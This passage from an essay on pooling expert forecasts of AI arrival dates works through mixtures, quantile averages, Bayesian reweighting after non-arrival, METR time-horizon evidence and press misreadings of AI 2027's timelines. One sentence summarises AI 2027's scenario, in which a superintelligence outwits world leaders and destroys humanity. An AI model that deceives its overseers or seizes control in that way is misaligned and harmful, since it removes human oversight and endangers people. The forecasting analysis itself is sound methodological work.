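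Probabilities for stated periods can go in one table. For the worked example it would look like this:

| Arrival | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture, equal weights | Mixture, 30% to 70% on the short camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 67% | 0.1% | 34% | 20% to 47% |
| 2032–2036 | 29% | 3% | 16% | 11% to 22% |
| 2037–2041 | 3% | 12% | 7% | 6% to 9% |
| 2042–2046 | 0.3% | 17% | 9% | 5% to 12% |
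| 2047–2051 | 0.1% | 17% | 9% | 5% to 12% |
| After 2051 | 0.01% | 50% | 25% | 15% to 35% |

Readers who prefer other weights can recalculate any row of the mixture by hand, but not the quantile average. A pooler who averages quantiles should therefore also publish each camp's dates at several probability levels.

### Density plots and cumulative plots

A density plot shows the mixture's two peaks, but their heights are misleading. The early peak is about six times as tall as the late one, although each camp supplies half the probability. Half the total probability lies after 2036, in what looks like a low tail. On an axis of log-years, the two peaks are equally tall. Printing the probability under each part of the curve would help prevent misreading.

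A cumulative plot nearly hides the peaks, because the late one appears only as a slight steepening that few readers would notice. But it shows the chance of arrival by any date directly, and it doesn't exaggerate the importance of a tall, narrow peak. Drawing both camps' curves behind the pooled one makes the split visible again.

Adamczewski considers the shaded band on his cumulative plot one of his most important changes to how the AI researchers' survey is presented. But a band covering the middle half of responses would not show whether a panel had split into camps. With two equal camps, the band at the end of 2036 would run from 3% to 97%. A broad crowd with no camps could produce the same band, but separate curves would distinguish the two cases.

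To describe the curve in words, he recommends giving two points on it instead of a median. He summarizes the survey by saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. For the worked example, the two points are 20% by mid-2030 and 80% by spring 2055. That is much better than giving the mixture's median, 2037, but it leaves out the less likely years between the camps' forecasts. Adding that arrival in 2037–2041 has only a 7% chance would fix this.

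Publishing several curves lets other people choose which one to repeat. Adamczewski found that the survey's result for all tasks had received far more coverage than its later result for all occupations, although the original analysts gave them equal prominence. A newspaper could likewise favor the short camp's curve. A pooled headline figure makes that less likely, provided the camps' curves stay next to it.

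### The case for publishing no pool

Some specialists would publish each camp's curve without combining them. Much of the argument comes from climate research. Keith (1996) took up the question in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, soon after he and Granger Morgan had studied climate experts' judgements. Morgan (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, thinks it is generally better to display the range of expert judgement than to combine it. He warns that if the experts use very different models of how things work, the combined curve may not adequately represent anyone's view. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that when experts belong to different schools of thought, it may be best to analyse the effect of each school's judgements separately.

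Morgan's way of choosing experts strengthens his case. He wants the panel to include every major perspective in a field and doesn't try to make it statistically representative, so an equally weighted pool of its members' forecasts wouldn't even describe opinion in the field.

But someone who has to act can't avoid weighting the camps. If success is worth the same under either plan, a foundation that funds the research institute instead of the crash programme is acting as if the short camp's weight is below 60%, even if it hasn't written down a number. Leaving out the pooled curve means readers have to weight the camps themselves, which is sensible when they have different evidence but also makes it easier for them to choose the curve they like. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects many government ministers to treat a wide range of credible dates as permission to believe whichever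 one they prefer.

Morgan also says that analysts should never combine experts' curves if the result will feed a non-linear model, one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its input. For a single input, the warning applies to the quantile average, which averages the camps' dates, but not to the mixture, which averages the model's results for each camp.

When a model has several inputs, pooling each one separately is a mistake, even if each pooled forecast is a mixture. Suppose the short camp expects AI in 4 years and widespread adoption 2 years later, while the long camp expects AI in 25 years and adoption 20 years after that. The camps then expect widespread adoption in 6 and 45 years. If a planner weights the camps equally, pools the arrival dates and adoption delays separately, and combines them as if they were unrelated, she gives half the probability to totals of 24 years (4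 + 20) and 27 years (25 + 2), which neither camp expects. She should do the whole calculation for each camp and mix only the final answers.

### How readers took the year in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies build a superintelligence that outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

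Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The median had moved later by the time they published, but basically everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the launch that Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and that the team had kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

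Even the most likely arrival year can have a low probability. Kokotajlo's later curve for AI that matches top human experts peaks in 2028, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

In January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and to reach superintelligence in 2034.

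The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It wrote that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, and that several articles had compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Some had also mistaken the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. The group accepted that the comparison was an easy mistake to make, because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

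Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The press was right that both had moved later, but some reports made the change look much larger than it was. In the worked example, the mixture's higher peak is in early 2030 and its median is at the start of 2037. Anyone who made the same mistake of comparing a peak with a median would report a delay of nearly seven years, even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

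The forecasts soon moved the other way. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. In the August update, the group estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The year in the title of its July essay, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a target rather than a forecast, as the essay proposes delaying superintelligence until then.

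### When the milestone fails to arrive

A published forecast should change as time passes, even if nobody learns anything except that AI hasn't arrived. Bayes' rule multiplies each camp's weight by the probability that camp gave to what happened. With S(t) for a camp's probability of no arrival within t years, as before, the short camp's new weight is

w S_short(t) / [w S_short(t) + (1 − w) S_long(t)].

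The short camp gave a 32.8% chance that AI would not arrive by the end of 2031, and the long camp gave 99.9%. If AI has not arrived by then, weights that started equal become 25% for the short camp and 75% for the long camp. The short camp's weight falls slowly at first, to 48% at the end of 2028 and 42% a year later, because that camp did not expect AI immediately. If AI still has not arrived by the end of 2036, the short camp's weight is 3%.

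If an early peak passes without AI arriving, that is therefore weak evidence against the forecaster. Suppose a pooler gave equal weight to Kokotajlo's curve, which peaks in 2028, and to the forecast of someone certain that AI wouldn't come so soon. If AI hadn't arrived by that peak, Kokotajlo's weight would fall only from 50% to 42%.

The table gives the chance of arrival in each five-year period, assuming AI has not arrived before it begins.

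| Five years starting | Short camp's weight | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 50% | 67% | 0.1% | 34% | 2% |
| January 2032 | 25% | 90% | 3% | 25% | 22% |
| January 2037 | 3% | 88% | 12% | 15% | 39% |
| January 2042 | 0.5% | 84% | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The mixture's five-year chance of arrival falls at first because the camp that expected AI soon loses weight faster than the long camp's chance rises. By 2037 the short camp has little weight left, and afterwards the mixture follows the long camp's rising chance. The quantile average has already blended the two camps into a single curve, so it can't shift weight from one to the other. Each year without AI brings it closer to its peak in 2038, and its chance keeps rising. In early 2037, a planner using the mixture would see its lowest five-year chance of arrival, while one using the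 quantile average would see a 39% chance.

If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the mixture's median also jumps from the start of 2037 to spring 2047. Journalists would call this a ten-year delay, though it follows entirely from the curve published in 2027. Publishing the table of conditional chances with that curve would let readers anticipate the jump.

Waiting does not always make the date more certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates could increase the uncertainty by spreading the probability over more years. In the worked example, five years without an arrival widen the mixture's 90% range by about two years.

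This arithmetic assumes that the forecasters allowed for whatever happened in those years. If a forecaster assumed the fastest feasible progress and governments then slowed AI down, non-arrival is only weak evidence against the forecast. As a crude correction, the pooler can leave out the lost time. If development had stopped for three of the first five years, she would read both curves at two years instead of five, and the short camp would keep 48% of the weight.

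### Averaging first or updating first

With the mixture, the pooler can rule out the years that have passed either before or after averaging. For any later period A,

P(A | no arrival by t) = Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)Pᵢ(A | no arrival by t) / Σ wᵢSᵢ(t).

The right-hand side is a mixture of the camps' updated curves, using their updated weights. Updating the curves but not the weights would put the chance of arrival in 2032–2036 at 47% instead of the correct 25%.

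With the quantile average, the order changes the answer. At the end of 2031 the same two camps can produce any of these:

| What the pooler does | New median | Arrival in 2032–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the original dates, then rules out the years to 2031 | summer 2041 | 22% |
| Rules out those years for each camp, then averages with equal weights | autumn 2042 | 14% |
| Does the same with weights of 25% and 75% | mid-2047 | 6% |

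Ruling out the first five years removes two thirds of the short camp's curve and almost none of the long camp's, so the quantile average then pairs different dates than before. The short camp's median wait, still measured from 2027, rises from 4 years to 6.5, while the long camp's stays at 25. The quantile average therefore depends on whether the pooler rules out those years before or after averaging. Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem, but a pooler who prefers the quantile average has to choose an order and should publish that choice before the years pass.

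### Reweighting by near-term evidence

Waiting until 2031 to learn which camp to trust would defeat much of the purpose of forecasting. Near-term events can shift the weights earlier:

new odds = old odds × P(result | short camp) / P(result | long camp)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. To use it, the pooler chooses something measurable on which the camps disagree, collects each camp's probabilities for the possible results in advance, and multiplies by the ratio once the result is known. Forecasters often don't supply such predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by then and says it is unfortunate that Anthropic offered no intermediate predictions to check.

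One candidate is the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI on software tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that AI completes four times out of five. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had recorded 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

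Those forecasts are too similar for the year-end reading to favor either group by much. Suppose each group's forecast is lognormal with a log-spread of 0.5. That spread is a guess, because the summary gives only medians. A reading of 6 hours would then be only 1.07 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts', and equal weights would shift to 52% for the superforecasters and 48% for the experts. Both groups would have underestimated progress, and both should revise their curves.

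The date when the horizon reaches 8 hours separates the groups better. In the next calculation, each group's wait from the end of April 2026 is lognormal, with its median at the end of the stated year and a log-spread of 1. Each group starts with a third of the weight.

| Group | Median year for 8 hours | Chance by end of 2027 | Weight if reached by then | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 32% | 64% | 27% |
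| Experts | 2030 | 15% | 31% | 34% |
| Public | 2037 | 3% | 5% | 39% |

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the horizon reaches 8 hours in time, the ratio between superforecasters and experts is 2.1. With a log-spread of 0.5 it would be 8.8, even though the medians are the same. Camps therefore need to write down probabilities, not just a best guess.

By the time AI can do 8-hour tasks with 80% success, METR may be unable to confirm it. METR said in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours on the easier measure of 50% success. In June METR described its figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. The pooler should decide in advance to leave the weights alone if METR can't measure the result, since a missing measurement doesn't count as a "no".

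Even a clean result would barely affect the forecast of AGI. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. A ratio of 2.1 would justify moving from equal weights to 68% on the superforecasters, which would shift a weighted average of those medians by about half a year. An indicator is useful only if the camps' forecasts of it follow from their rival accounts of AI. Their forecasts of the time horizon do so only loosely, since someone could expect rapid progress on coding and still think open-ended work is decades away.

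The AI Futures Project says nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now combines forecasts based on time horizon, company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It gives uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and that its excess over 1 doubles every five months. He thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. His figures imply an uplift of 3 by early 2027 and an automated coder by about mid-2028.

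A sceptic could make the test sharper by writing down a slower path for the same quantity. But the camps would have to agree on one way to measure it before the results could reduce either camp's weight in the pooled forecast, and existing methods give very different results. The update cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is biased downward, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average of 4.

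A detailed scenario also gives forecasters specific events to check, which may be the best reason to write one. The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027 against events. It considers the early 2026 section on coding automation very accurate, but it has seen no sign of the consolidation of Chinese AI projects that the scenario described for mid-2026. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

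The group is grading its own predictions, though, and has dropped some of the older ones from the evaluation. The grade alone also can't provide a likelihood ratio, because progress at 75% of the scenario's pace favours the short camp only to the extent that the long camp expected slower progress. Calculating the ratio requires predictions from the long camp about the same events.

### When the camps change their curves

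Forecasters will revise their curves while the pooler reweights them. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the AI Futures Project's median for full coding automation shifted by roughly three to five years in late 2025, mainly because the group had improved its model of how AI speeds up AI research. A weight based on the old model's record may not suit the new one.

Forecasters also change camps. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, judging from a probability he gave at the time, and 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. A pooler who sorted forecasters by their predicted dates would have put Kokotajlo in the long camp in 2018 and Lifland there in 2021. Poolers should therefore assign weights to accounts of how AI will develop, not to the people who currently hold them.

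When forecasters switch camps, a pooler can count the same evidence twice. Suppose AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031 and half the short camp's members have moved to the long camp, leaving the short camp with 25% of the panel. That share already reflects their reaction to AI not having arrived. If the pooler also applies Bayes' rule for the five years that passed without AI, the short camp's weight falls to about 10%.

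The opposite error is to reset a camp's weight after every miss. At the end of 2031, the short camp might publish a new curve with a median wait of another 4 years. If the camps were weighted equally again, the mixture would give a 35% chance of arrival in the next five years, slightly more than it gave in 2027. If the short camp kept the 25% weight it had after its earlier misses, the chance would be 19%.

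To avoid both errors, the pooler can keep every published curve and use the old ones to update the weights. She then has to decide whether a new curve continues the old account or replaces it. If the short camp has only moved its dates, its new curve should keep the reduced weight. If the camp has found a specific mistake and can show that the corrected account would have predicted the past five years better, she should restore some of the weight.
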